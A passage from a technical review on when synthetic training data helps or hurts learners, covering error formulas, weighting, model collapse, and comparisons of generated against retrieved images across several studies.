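| 100 | 0.0056 | 0.0075 | 0.0150 |
| 400 | 0.0036 | 0.0084 | 0.0276 |
| unlimited | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | 0.0400 |

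With the smallest bias, adding more generated draws always reduces the error. With *b* = 0.1, the error is lowest at 100 generated draws, and with unlimited draws it returns to what it was with none. With *b* = 0.2, the best number of generated draws is about 14, and the gain is slight.

To find the best number in general, write *s* for the generated share, *m*/(*n* + *m*). The error is then *s*²*b*² + (1 − *s*)σ²/*n*, which is lowest at *s* = σ²/(2*nb*²). This is a real optimum only if it is below 1, so the error follows a U-shaped curve when

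$$2nb^2>\sigma^2,\qquad\text{with its minimum at}\qquad m^*=\frac{n\sigma^2}{2nb^2-\sigma^2}.$$

The gain from generated data disappears at twice the best share. For *b* = 0.2 the best share is one eighth, and beyond one quarter (33 generated draws) the real draws alone give a lower error. If the best share is above one half, the error rises beyond it but never returns to the real-only level, so a U-shaped curve does not by itself mean that a large amount of generated data is worse than none. If *b* is larger than about σ, even a single generated draw increases the error.

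Collecting more real data makes generated data less useful. With *b* = 0.1, increasing the number of real draws from 100 to 1,000 lowers the best number of generated draws from 100 to 53, and the reduction in error falls from 25% to 2.5%.

### Giving generated examples less weight

We don't have to count every draw equally. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, start from the same formula and then give the generated draws a total weight *w*, whatever their number. The error becomes

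$$w^2b^2+w^2\frac{\sigma^2}{m}+(1-w)^2\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Take the worst finite case in the table, 400 draws with *b* = 0.2. Counting each draw equally gives them 80% of the weight and an error of 0.0276. The best weight is 19%, which lowers the error to 0.0081, better than any number of equally weighted draws could do. At the best weight the error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{b^2+\sigma^2/m}{b^2+\sigma^2/m+\sigma^2/n}.$$

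The fraction is always below 1, so the generated draws help however far off they are. Jain and colleagues trace this to Stein's paradox, a classical result in statistics that moving an estimated mean slightly towards an arbitrary point can make it more accurate on average. But the gain from a bad source is tiny, a quarter of one per cent when *b* = 2. The calculation also assumes that we know *b*. Stein's analysis shows how to choose the weight from the data when the mean has at least three coordinates. In practice, people try several weights and keep the one that does best on real validation data.

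Jain and colleagues propose a scaling law, an approximate formula for how error depends on the amount of data, that extends this to other learners. They call the extra examples surrogate data, which may come from a generator or simply from a cheaper dataset. For *n* real and *m* surrogate examples,

$$\text{error}-R_*\approx w^2B+\Big[w^2S(m)^{1/\beta}+(1-w)^2E(n)^{1/\beta}\Big]^\beta.$$

*R*<sub>*</sub> is the lowest possible error. *E*(*n*) is the excess over *R*<sub>*</sub> after training on the real examples alone, *B* is the excess that would remain after training on unlimited surrogate examples alone, and *S*(*m*) is the further excess from having only *m* of them. β describes how fast error falls with more data. With β = 1, the law is the mean-estimation formula, where *B* = *b*². To use the law, a practitioner trains models on each source separately at a few dataset sizes, fits the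 curves, and computes the weight and the number of surrogate examples that minimise the predicted error.

They tested the law on film reviews from IMDB, using Rotten Tomatoes reviews or Goodreads book reviews as surrogate data. They also tested it on CIFAR-10, adding the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, which has none of the same classes. A third test used gene activity to predict how long cancer patients would live without their disease progressing, with 3,580 women as real data and 3,640 men as surrogate data. The law predicted the error well for most combinations of real and surrogate data. With film reviews, adding surrogate data at equal weight could raise the error, but at the best weight the error always fell as either kind of data increased. None of the surrogate data came from a generator, so applying the law to generated images or text is an extrapolation.

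### Generated data as a regulariser

If the generated examples are unlimited, changing their weight is like changing the strength of a regulariser, a penalty that pulls the learner towards some preferred answer. Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Real Data*, build their theory on this idea. They begin with kernel regression, which fits a smooth function *f* to noisy measurements. The generator has its own function *g*, and the learner minimises

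$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)^2+\alpha\,\|f-g\|^2.$$

Here α stands for the mixing ratio. A small α leaves the learner free to fit the noise in the real measurements, and a large one makes it copy the generator. Shidani and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors,

$$\text{test error}\;\lesssim\;\frac{D+\sigma^2}{n\alpha^2}+\alpha^{2-\frac1{4r}}D.$$

*D* measures how far *g* is from the true function, with extra weight on fine detail; σ² is the noise in the real measurements; and *r*, at least ½, describes how strongly the kernel favours smooth functions. Minimising the bound gives the best number of generated examples, again up to a constant factor:

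$$m^*\asymp\Big(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{D}\Big)^{\frac{4r}{16r+1}}\,n^{\frac{12r+1}{16r+1}}.$$

Noisier real data and a closer generator both raise the optimal number of generated examples, but slowly, because the first exponent is never more than ¼. The exponent of *n*, the number of real examples, is always between 0.75 and 0.78. With sixteen times as much real data, the optimal number of generated examples is therefore about eight times as large, which halves the ratio of generated to real examples.

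In a simulation with 15 noisy measurements, the error followed a U-shaped curve with its minimum close to the predicted one. When *g* matched the true function exactly, the U-shape disappeared and the error was lowest with the strongest pull towards the generator.

However, a U-shape isn't evidence that a generator adds useful information. Setting *g* to zero turns the method into ordinary ridge regression, which pulls every prediction towards zero and also has a best strength. The generator is useful only if it beats ridge regression at that strength. The bound also can't show whether the best mixture beats the real data alone, because the bound goes to infinity as α approaches zero, while the learner's actual error may not.

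Shidani and colleagues leave out the sampling noise of the generated examples, in effect assuming an unlimited supply. They do this because the usual bounds give no useful optimum. Under those bounds, it is best to add nothing if the distribution gap is above a threshold and as much as possible if it is below. This is because they add a gap term proportional to *s* to a sampling term proportional to √(1 − *s*), and the sum bends downwards, so its lowest point is always at one end. The first two terms of the excess-risk bound for closed-set augmentation also have this form. In the mean example, by contrast, the bias enters squared, as *s*²*b*², which makes the error curve bend upwards.

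Their more general theorem covers other learners and measures the distribution gap by the Wasserstein distance. If the generated data have weight *s* in the training loss, then

$$\text{expected error}\;\lesssim\;R_*+s\,\xi\,W_2(P,G)+(1-s)\,L^{\frac{2d}{d+2}}\,\Delta^{\frac{2}{d+2}}.$$

*R*<sub>*</sub> is now the lowest error that any learner of this kind can reach, and ξ is a constant that depends on the loss and the learner. The last term is the error from depending on a small real sample. *L* limits how sharply the learner's output can change between similar inputs, and *d* is the number of dimensions along which the real data actually vary. Δ is the sum of three parts, proportional to *R*<sub>*</sub>/*s*, 1/(*sn*) and the Wasserstein distance. A larger *s* reduces the last term but increases the gap term, so the best value is again in between. If the gap is zero, the best weight is 1.

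This result depends on several assumptions. The loss must be smooth and strongly convex in the prediction, as squared error is. Real data must not be too sparse anywhere in the region they occupy. The learner must find the exact minimum of the combined loss, the best possible error must already be small, and the generator must already be close to the target. The theorem also treats the generator as given, so it does not cover the dependence that arises when generator and learner share a training set. Even when all these assumptions hold, reducing Δ tightens the bound only slightly for complicated data. With *d* = 20, halving Δ reduces the last term by only about 6%.

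### Brain scans and photographs

Shidani and colleagues tested the prediction on outlining multiple sclerosis lesions in brain MRI scans, a task where labelled data are scarce. They gave the learner 100 real scans, or about 4,500 image slices, added slices from a diffusion model at mixing ratios from 0.25 to 8, and measured its loss on 20 other scans. More real scans steadily lowered the loss. Generated slices lowered it up to a ratio of about 2, then raised it.

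They then deliberately degraded the generated slices by sampling from noisier stages of the diffusion process. The U-shape became sharper and the best ratio fell, as the theory predicts. The runs used three random seeds, but larger mixtures could train for more steps because training stopped at 800 epochs or when the loss plateaued.

The formula for the best ratio gave 1.958, almost exactly what Shidani and colleagues observed, but this agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks because the result depends on how the pixel values are scaled. They used the original scale, and after the usual normalisation to unit variance the formula gives 0.12. Rescaling the pixels does not change what the scans show, so a sound estimate should not change sixteenfold. Shidani and colleagues list this sensitivity as a limitation. They also suggest that the formula could replace most of a search over ratios,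 which took them about 222 GPU-hours, but until someone establishes which scale to use, trying a few ratios on validation data is safer.

On CIFAR-10, they used 500 photographs and a small convolutional network. Accuracy kept rising as they added more images from their best generator, while adding images with added noise brought diminishing returns or lowered it. They say the generator was trained on 50,000 images separate from the learner's training and validation photographs. CIFAR-10's official training set has only 50,000 images, so their description of the split cannot be quite right.

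In both experiments, the generator had trained on real examples that the learner did not have. The scan generator had trained on the rest of the collection from the same imaging company, so its slices could carry information about other patients. The results therefore apply to external generators rather than to closed-set augmentation. Shidani and colleagues recommend ratios between 1 and 2 as a starting point. One reason not to treat this as a rule is that Kua and Song's weaker learners on CIFAR-10 were still improving at a ratio of 8.

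### Thirty recorded flights

The same generated data can help or hurt depending on what else the learner is given. Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, recorded a Brazilian Air Force pilot flying a "pop-up attack" 30 times in an F-16 simulator. In this manoeuvre, the aircraft climbs from low altitude, rolls and dives towards a ground target. The researchers trained networks to predict the pilot's pitch, roll and throttle commands from the aircraft's state, and kept 30% of the recordings for testing.

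In one version, the networks' inputs were seven quantities that instruments measure directly, such as altitude and distance to the target. The full version added nine more, including velocities and accelerations. A VAE generated between 7 and 150 extra samples. The table gives *R*² for a simple feed-forward network and for a GRU, which takes a short sequence of past states as input. *R*² is the share of the variation in the commands that the predictions explain.

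| Extra samples | Feed-forward, 7 inputs | GRU, 7 inputs | Feed-forward, 16 inputs | GRU, 16 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.323 | 0.670 | 0.726 | 0.971 |
| 7 | 0.277 | 0.683 | 0.698 | 0.958 |
| 15 | 0.312 | 0.683 | 0.616 | 0.954 |
| 150 | 0.439 | 0.681 | 0.397 | 0.937 |

With seven inputs, the feed-forward network improved once it had enough generated samples, peaking at 0.455 with 60, although its average error in the commands rose slightly. The GRU hardly changed. With all sixteen inputs, every network got steadily worse as the number of samples increased. Dantas and colleagues conclude that when no real information is missing, the generated samples only add a mismatch.

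The mean example supports this explanation, since a smaller real-only error leaves less variance to remove and the same bias does more damage. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the feed-forward network with sixteen inputs had plenty of room to improve and still lost more than any other. The VAE may have produced velocities and accelerations that did not fit the pilot's commands, which would harm only a network that took them as inputs. Dantas and colleagues did not test this. They also had only about nine test recordings, all from a single pilot, so the exact figures could easily change.

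### Training each model on the last one's output

So far the generator has been fixed. If people publish its output and others train new generators on it, errors can build up from one round to the next. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse.

In the earlier example of 100 real draws with variance 1, suppose we estimate the mean, replace the draws with 100 new ones generated around that estimate, and repeat. For simplicity, we hold the variance of the generated draws at 1. Each round adds a new random error with variance 0.01 to the earlier ones, and later rounds can't correct these errors because the real draws are gone. After ten rounds of fitting, the expected squared error is 0.10, ten times that of the original estimate.

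Now keep everything, adding 100 draws from the newest model each time and averaging the whole collection. In round *t* the new draws are only 1/*t* of the total, so their random error counts for 1/*t*² as much. The expected squared error is

$$0.01\left(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots+\tfrac1{t^2}\right),$$

which is 0.0155 after ten rounds and never exceeds 0.0165. The first two terms give the 0.0125 from the earlier example, in which we averaged 100 real draws with 100 generated from them. Accumulating limits the damage, but the result is still worse than the original 100 draws.

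A larger training set alone does not explain the difference. If the set grows to 100*t* draws in round *t* but all of them come from the latest model, the error grows in proportion to 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, reaching 0.029 after ten rounds and rising slowly without limit. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) analyses sets that grow faster, in proportion to *t* raised to a power above 1. In the mean example, such growth keeps the error bounded even without the real draws.

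Rare cases are especially likely to be lost. If 1% of a population belongs to a rare type, a sample of 100 misses it about 37% of the time. A generator trained on that sample that only reproduces the types it has seen will never produce the rare one, and neither will any later generator trained on its output alone.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing earlier data with accumulating it, using small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) trained on simple children's stories. Each new model trained either only on stories generated by its predecessor or on those stories plus all the earlier data. Replacing the data raised the test loss round after round, while accumulating it kept the loss level or lowered it. When they replaced the data but generated enough each round to match the size of the accumulated set, the models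 still got worse, but more slowly.

A diffusion model for the shapes of molecules behaved much the same over eight rounds, except that replacement did nearly all its damage in the first round on generated data. The exception was VAEs trained on photographs of faces, whose test error rose even under accumulation, though far more slowly than under replacement. Under accumulation, details such as glasses disappeared from the pictures, while under replacement the VAEs ended up producing essentially one face.

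Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that, for linear regression, accumulation keeps the error below a fixed limit no matter how many rounds follow. This limit does not guarantee improvement, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites earlier work in which accumulation added so much generated data that the final model did worse than one trained on real data alone.

### Strong model collapse

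A single round can be enough to cause trouble if the generated share stays fixed while the dataset grows. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied linear regression with *N* examples in total, a share *s* of them generated by a rule that differs from the true one. With *d* input dimensions and many more examples than dimensions,

$$\text{test error}\approx\frac{\sigma^2d}{N}+s^2c^2,$$

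where *c*² measures how different the two rules are. This is the mean-estimation formula again, with *c* in the place of *b*. As *N* grows, the sampling term vanishes and the bias stays. Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse, because even a generated share of 1% eventually stops further data from helping.

How soon that matters depends on the size of the bias. In the mean example with *b* = 0.2, a 1% share of generated data leaves an error of 0.000004 that no amount of data removes. The sampling error falls to that level only at 250,000 draws. Discarding the generated 1% becomes better above about 2,500 real draws, but the difference at that point is tiny.

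Dohmatob and colleagues found that the improvement from extra data levelled off in two-layer networks trained on MNIST digits when another network had supplied some of the labels, with added noise. In small GPT-2 language models trained on partly generated stories, moderate shares of generated data slowed the improvement. The researchers expect it to stop eventually, but their experiments did not go that far. Their theory also predicts that poor generated data usually harm larger models more, though this can reverse when the model is large compared with its training set.

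Dohmatob and colleagues argue that weighting, as Jain and colleagues propose, does not solve the problem, because the best weight for the generated data tends to zero as the data grow. In a simulation with 10,000 real examples and 100 dimensions, it was already close to zero. In Jain and colleagues' formula too, the best weight and the relative gain both shrink towards zero as *n* increases. Their advice is for people with little real data, whereas Dohmatob and colleagues' is for people with so much that the remaining bias dominates. Dohmatob and colleagues also tried mixing real and generated data in equal parts over several rounds. The error then fell at the normal rate again, but it stayed above that of a model trained on the real half alone.

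Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that much of the disagreement in the literature on collapse is about what the word means. In 28 papers they found eight definitions, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, the loss of rare cases, and a change in how error falls with more data. The last is closest to Dohmatob and colleagues' result. In one face-generator experiment, FID doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it counted this as collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who reserve the word for error that keeps growing, did not.

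Schaeffer and colleagues also object that many of the most alarming results come from deleting all earlier data after every round, which they consider unrealistic because developers keep collecting both real and generated text. This is a strong objection to experiments that replace the data, but the bias in Dohmatob and colleagues' formula remains, because the formula assumes plenty of real data and does not depend on repeated rounds. Schaeffer and colleagues still regard the loss of rare cases as a real threat, and average test error can hide this loss.

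## What does a generator trained on outside data contribute?

A closed-set generator can't draw a hydrofoil if there are none in its training photographs. Stable Diffusion learned from a much wider source, LAION-2B, a web collection of about two billion captioned images. Someone building a ship classifier can use it to generate hydrofoils and add the pictures to the training set. If accuracy then improves, the cause may be the more varied examples, which can help even in closed-set augmentation, the classifier's indirect access to photographs outside its original training set, or both. Kua and Song note that many influential studies used pretrained generators and so mix the two effects.

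### How outside knowledge reaches the learner

A text-to-image diffusion model trains on captioned images and learns to remove noise in a way that fits the caption. After many examples, its weights roughly encode what "hydrofoil" refers to, including the usual angles and backgrounds. The model uses this information to generate images from a prompt containing the word, and a learner trained on those images and their labels acquires some of it.

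Let *E* be the outside data, and as before let *D* be the training set, *S* the generated samples and θ whatever we want to know about the world. The data-processing inequality now leaves room for new information, but it still sets a limit:

$$I(\theta;D,S)\le I(\theta;D,E).$$

The samples can contain information that is not in *D*, but the learner can't learn more from them than it could have learned from *D* and *E* directly.

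The mean-estimation example, where 100 real draws give an expected squared error of 0.01, shows both sides of this. Suppose an outside collection holds 400 more draws from the same distribution. Averaging all 500 gives an error of 0.002. If we can't use those 400 draws, but a generator fits a normal distribution to them and produces 400 new ones, averaging these with the real draws gives 0.0036, which is still most of the improvement. With unlimited generated draws, given 80% of the weight, the error falls to 0.002 and no further. This matches the error from using the original 400 draws directly, because the generated draws now carry all the information about the mean that the originals did.

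Image generators can fall short of this limit by losing detail. In practice, they can also do better than the originals if their assumptions organise a messy source in a way the learner could not. Only experiments can show which effect is larger.

### Must the source know something new?

Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues argue in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) that generated data can improve performance on a target only if its source holds relevant information about the target that the training set lacks. Suppose a clinic's records include very few patients from some group. A generator trained on those records reproduces the shortage and may exaggerate it, so its output doesn't make the data more representative. Another institution's records or a pretrained model might supply the missing information.

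Outside information can also come in through captions. Captions on the web are often short and leave out much of what the picture shows. Kulynych and colleagues cite work by James Betker and colleagues, who trained a captioning model on detailed descriptions and used it to rewrite the captions in an image generator's training set. The resulting generator followed prompts more closely, although the images were unchanged. The new information came from the detailed descriptions used to train the captioning model.

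Read literally, the condition is too strong, because ConvNeXt-V2 gained more than 24 points on CIFAR-100 from a generator trained only on the learner's own photographs. Kulynych and colleagues allow for such cases, since they accept that closed-set augmentation can act as regularisation and help on data from the training distribution. But they deny that it can systematically correct for a target that differs from that distribution.

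Even this narrower claim has a possible exception. If every ship in the training set faces left and half the ships in the target face right, mirrored copies would help on the target without any new photographs. Kulynych and colleagues could answer that the idea of mirroring came from outside the data, and they do count domain knowledge as a possible source. That answer keeps the rule true but makes it less useful as a test, because the assumptions built into any closed-set generator would then count as an outside source too, and we can't use the rule to predict which ones will help. The rule works best for facts that no general assumption would supply, such as what a hydrofoil looks like or how a rare disease appears on a scan.

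Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a gain either, because the generator may fail to pass the information on, or the learner may already have it. Checking whether the samples helped requires labelled data from the target. Kulynych and colleagues point out that a few hundred examples may be enough for this check, even where training would need thousands.

### First results with pretrained generators

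In *Is synthetic data from generative models ready for image recognition?*, He, Sun and colleagues (2022) used GLIDE, an early open text-to-image model, to improve CLIP. CLIP is a network trained on captioned images so that a picture and its caption have similar features. It can classify pictures without labelled examples of the classes (zero-shot recognition) by checking which class name fits best. For each class, a language model expanded the name into 200 sentences, and GLIDE generated 2,000 images from them. The researchers used CLIP's scores to discard poor matches, then trained only the final layer on the rest.

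Across 17 datasets, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 version of CLIP rose by 4.31 points on average. The largest gain was on EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite photographs, where accuracy rose from 37.51% to 55.37%. It rose by 0.45 points on ImageNet and 0.01 on a food dataset. He and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to GLIDE's training data, though they had no access to that data and judged from the images GLIDE produced. GLIDE's pictures of textures, for instance, were noisy, and accuracy on the texture dataset rose by less than a point.

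Some of the gain on other datasets came from a weak baseline. In the main results, the baseline uses a plain prompt, "a photo of a" followed by the class name. With the more elaborate prompts from the original CLIP paper, the baseline on CIFAR-100 rose from 35.35% to 41.94%, and the gain from generated images shrank from 10.34 points to 6.76. On EuroSAT the better prompts made no difference.

He and colleagues also tried few-shot recognition, with between one and sixteen real images per class. Generated images still helped, but less as the number of real images grew. On EuroSAT with sixteen real images per class, adding 800 generated ones raised accuracy from 85.83% to 88.47%. About half of this gain came from starting the denoising from noised real images instead of pure noise, which kept the results closer to the target. When they trained a network from scratch on CIFAR-100's classes, without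 CLIP, 50,000 generated images worked only about as well as 9,500 real ones.

Shekoofeh Azizi and colleagues at Google started with far more real data. In *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, they fine-tuned Imagen, a large text-to-image model, on ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs. Without fine-tuning, images generated from short class prompts made a very poor training set, partly because a class name can refer to several things. Adding 1.2 million images from the fine-tuned model raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.39% to 78.17%. The gain was 1.11 points for a small vision transformer and 0.29 for the strongest ResNet they tried.

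At the highest resolution, adding more generated images eventually hurt accuracy. The ResNet-50's gain fell from 1.73 points at a mixing ratio of 1 to 0.36 at a ratio of 3, and at a ratio of 9 the model was 2.69 points worse than with real photographs alone. With images of 64 by 64 pixels, accuracy kept rising up to a ratio of 9. Azizi and colleagues suggest that small images contain less information, which leaves more room for augmentation, and that bias in the generator may explain the losses at larger sizes.

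The paper describes this as a transfer of knowledge from the generator to the classifier. Its results also give a rough estimate of how much the outside data mattered. A ResNet-50 trained only on generated images scored 63.02% with an earlier diffusion model that had learned from ImageNet alone, and 64.96% with the fine-tuned Imagen at 256 by 256 pixels. The difference is about two points, though the two generators also differ in design. Enlarging the images to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels raised the score to 69.24%, even though the classifier saw them shrunk back to the smaller size. A part of Imagen that had never trained on ImageNet did the enlarging, so this improvement may also have come from outside data. A ResNet-50 trained on real photographs scored 73.09%.

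### How accuracy grows with the number of generated images

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, trained classifiers entirely on images from Stable Diffusion, Imagen or Muse and tested them on ImageNet photographs. Between 125,000 and 4 million training images, the test loss *L* followed a power law in the number of images *N*:

$$L\propto N^{-k}.$$

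Doubling the number of images multiplies the loss by 2<sup>−*k*</sup>, so a larger *k* means extra images help more. The wording of the prompts and the guidance scale both affected *k* a good deal. Raising the guidance scale makes images fit the prompt better but also makes them more alike. Even with the best settings, *k* was well below its value for real photographs.

The average hides large differences between classes. For some classes, generated images improved accuracy faster than real ones did, but for others they hardly helped in any number because the generator drew the wrong thing. Across the thousand classes, Fan and colleagues found that *k* tended to be higher where a strong classifier could recognise the generated images, and that it had almost no relation to how varied the images within a class were. The main limit was therefore how accurately the generator could depict each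 class.

The order reversed on two test sets of drawings and other artistic renditions, where classifiers trained on enough of Muse's images beat those trained on ImageNet's photographs. Kulynych and colleagues' argument predicts this kind of result, since ImageNet is mostly photographs while the web is full of drawings. The advantage was larger with a set of 80 prompt templates, including some for cartoons or sketches.

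Fan and colleagues also trained CLIP models from scratch on up to 371 million captions. In the mixed runs, they paired each caption with a real image and a generated one and picked one of the two at random each time the caption came up, so the number of captions and epochs stayed the same. The table gives zero-shot accuracy averaged over 15 datasets.

| Captions | Generated images only | Real images only | Both |
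|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.9 | 9.9 | 16.5 |
| 8 million | 27.4 | 41.5 | 45.6 |
| 128 million | 42.9 | 62.3 | 63.4 |
| 371 million | 48.8 | 65.7 | 66.1 |

Mixing generated images with real ones helps a lot at one million captions but barely at 371 million, where real images alone did better on nine of the 15 datasets. Stable Diffusion, which generated the images, was trained on far more than a million image-caption pairs. At one million captions, the mixed runs therefore had indirect access to much more data than the real-only runs, and this advantage shrank as the real collection grew.

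### Using the original photographs instead

If the value lies in the outside data, we could skip the generator and train on the relevant part of those data. Burg et al. (2023), in *Image Retrieval Outperforms Diffusion Models on Data Augmentation*, tested this by searching the web collection used to train Stable Diffusion for the images closest to each class name. They compared these with images from about eleven ways of prompting and fine-tuning the generator. The added images doubled the training set in each case. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 in per cent.

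| Added images | A tenth of ImageNet | Full ImageNet | Caltech256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 76.1 | 59.3 |
| Generated, best prompts | 60.9 | 78.7 | 68.2 |
| Generated, best fine-tuned model | 61.2 | 78.8 | 68.1 |
| Retrieved | 62.6 | 79.0 | 68.4 |

Retrieval came first on all three datasets, but its lead was clear only on the small ImageNet set. The differences on the other two were within the margin of error. Burg et al. estimate that on the small set it would take four to five times as many generated images to match the retrieved ones. Leakage can't explain retrieval's lead there, since only 11 of about 127,000 test images turned up among the retrieved ones. Neither method did nearly as well as adding the same number of extra ImageNet photographs, which gave 70.2%.

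Part of the shortfall came from ambiguous class names. "Papillon" is a breed of dog in ImageNet but also French for butterfly, which caused errors in both search and generation. The generator also produced modern desktop computers, while ImageNet's are decades old. Fine-tuning corrected the computer images, but the model still didn't beat retrieval.

In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) made the same comparison with a stronger learner, a CLIP model adapted to five recognition tasks. They retrieved images from LAION-2B by class name or by similarity, generated others with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and kept only the 30% of each set that best matched their labels. On a dataset of aircraft models, 139,000 generated images raised accuracy from 64.9% to 68.7%, and the same number of retrieved images raised it to 82.7%. Retrieved images matched or beat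 generated ones on all five tasks. Generated images sometimes lowered zero-shot accuracy, including on ImageNet, while retrieved images never did.

It took about 500,000 generated images of aircraft to match 15,000 retrieved ones. A learner trained on the full retrieved set plus generated images did worse than one trained on the retrieved set alone, so the generated images did not seem to contain anything useful that the retrieved ones lacked.

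To find out what the generated images were missing, Geng and colleagues added noise to the retrieved photographs and had Stable Diffusion remove it. The results kept the original content but picked up the generator's visual flaws. Even a little of this treatment lowered accuracy on aircraft, while ImageNet accuracy fell only after a lot of it. Yet heavily treated photographs still trained better learners than fully generated images, so visual flaws are only part of the problem, and the rest is in the content. For example, an Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but Stable Diffusion often got the engines or the wheels wrong. Such details distinguish one aircraft model from another, though they hardly matter for telling an aeroplane from a cat.

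The CLIP learner in this experiment had already trained on LAION-2B, so the retrieved aircraft images were not new to it, yet it still gained nearly 18 points. This complicates any explanation based on information alone. Retrieval gave the learner a selection of relevant images with class labels attached. A generator prompted for aircraft also selects relevant data, and some of the benefit of generators in earlier studies probably came from this selection. Geng and colleagues make this point about studies that compared images generated for a specific task with a general collection of real images. Such a comparison attributes the effect of choosing relevant data to the generator.

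These results show that, in ordinary photography, most of what a pretrained generator contributes is also available, often at higher quality, in the photographs it was trained on, though they don't show that generated images are useless.

### When retrieval is not an option

Retrieval requires access to the source data, and laws, contracts or patient privacy may prevent that access. Geng and colleagues accept that generated data remain valuable in such cases. For example, a generator trained on hospital scans could in principle pass on knowledge from them to people who cannot access the scans.

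This is a good reason to generate data, but it doesn't make the generated data safe to share. Kulynych and colleagues stress that records don't protect privacy just because they are artificial. If a generated dataset gives accurate enough answers to too many questions about the original, an attacker can reconstruct people's records from it. Adding carefully measured noise during training can limit this risk, though it also makes the data somewhat less accurate.

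Convenience is a weaker reason to use a generator. Fan and colleagues point out that Stable Diffusion takes up about 5 gigabytes and LAION-2B tens of terabytes, but searching LAION-2B doesn't require downloading all of it. For retrieval, Burg et al. needed a 1.6-terabyte index and 28.5 hours on a machine without a graphics processor, while generating their images took 867 GPU-hours. However, LAION lists web addresses, and some of the images at those addresses have disappeared, so they can't be retrieved.

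A generator can also combine things that no photograph shows together. Burg et al. give the example of an astronaut riding a horse. If the target includes rare combinations, such as a familiar animal in an unfamiliar setting, a generator can produce thousands of examples where a search may find none. The information limit allows this because whoever writes the prompt knows that the combination is possible and how to label it. The blended faces in the closed-set experiments worked in a similar way.

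For object recognition, though, this is still mostly a proposal. Both retrieval studies recommend generating compositions that are rare or absent in the source, but their experiments used ordinary prompts for ordinary classes. Geng and colleagues mention an earlier medical study in which generated images beat retrieved ones. That generator had been adapted to real medical images that a web search could not supply, so the generated images had a better source as well as a different method.

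### Newer generators

Newer image generators produce much better-looking images than Stable Diffusion 1.5, but in one comparison those images were worse training data. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) compares ResNet-50 classifiers trained on images from 13 text-to-image models and tested on real photographs. Training on real ImageNet images gave 73.0% accuracy. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest of the 13 models, gave 45.5%, the best result of any generator. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large gave 28.2%, Flux-dev 19.3% and Qwen's image model 9.9%.

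The classifiers fit these images well. The one trained on Qwen's pictures classified new Qwen pictures with 97.9% accuracy. This suggests that the newer models draw each class in a distinctive, uniform way, so a classifier trained on their images can easily tell the generated classes apart but is unprepared for the variety of real images. The decline was not perfectly steady, since Stable Diffusion 3.0 reached 39.4%, well above the older version 2.1. Fan and colleagues found that prompts and guidance settings can also change such scores considerably, so the ranking may not hold with other prompts or settings. Because the classifiers trained on generated images alone, the scores don't measure how much the same images would add to real ones.

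*Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) reports more encouraging results for fine-tuned generators. On common classes, diffusion models produced recognisable images without fine-tuning, but the method of fine-tuning still affected the learner's accuracy. Fine-tuning helped most clearly on CIFAR-100, whose photographs are far smaller than the images the generator normally makes. The generator could already produce recognisable beavers, and fine-tuning made them look more like the beavers in CIFAR's pictures.

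These results don't show whether retrieval would still outperform the newest models. The comparison requires a generator whose training images are public, and the early versions of Stable Diffusion were the only modern text-to-image models that met this requirement when Geng and colleagues did their work.

### Where outside knowledge runs out

A generator trained on web data has learned much less about X-rays than about dogs. *Free-Lunch Augmentation* (Zhuang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests generators on such unfamiliar material. The task is to find and outline objects in specialised images, starting from a detector trained on everyday photographs and only one, five or ten new examples per class. The detector performed worse when trained with extra examples generated by standard methods than when trained on the few originals alone.

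They took real images, added noise, and had three diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, reconstruct them. They then compared the originals and the results using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two sets of features show the same pattern of similarities among images. If *X* and *Y* hold the features of the original and reconstructed images, one row per image and with the averages subtracted, its simplest form is

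$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F},$$

where ‖·‖<sub>*F*</sub> is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A value of 1 means that the pattern has survived completely.

CKA was about the same in familiar and specialised domains for flipped images, but for the diffusion models' images it was much lower in specialised domains. The models' reconstructions of everyday photographs still showed the same kind of thing as the originals, while their reconstructions of specialised images often destroyed the content. Zhuang and colleagues think the models can't separate noise from meaningful detail in kinds of images that were rare in their training data, and fill in whatever their training makes likely.

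They support this by showing that similarity recovers when they add less noise. But this recovery would happen under almost any explanation, because a model given an almost intact image has little left to generate. The contrast between domains is better evidence. CKA can't measure usefulness by itself, since an exact copy would score 1 and add nothing. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between keeping the original information and adding something new.

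When they cropped objects and backgrounds and processed them separately, the backgrounds consistently lost less of their content. An unfamiliar object may stand in front of a fairly ordinary green or grey surface, which the generator has seen many times. Their method therefore adds only weak noise and repaints either the background or the object, using a selection step to decide which result to keep. When it repaints the background, it keeps the object from one of the few real examples and generates new surroundings. The method set new best results on six detection datasets, and on four more for segmentation, the task of marking an object's exact pixels.

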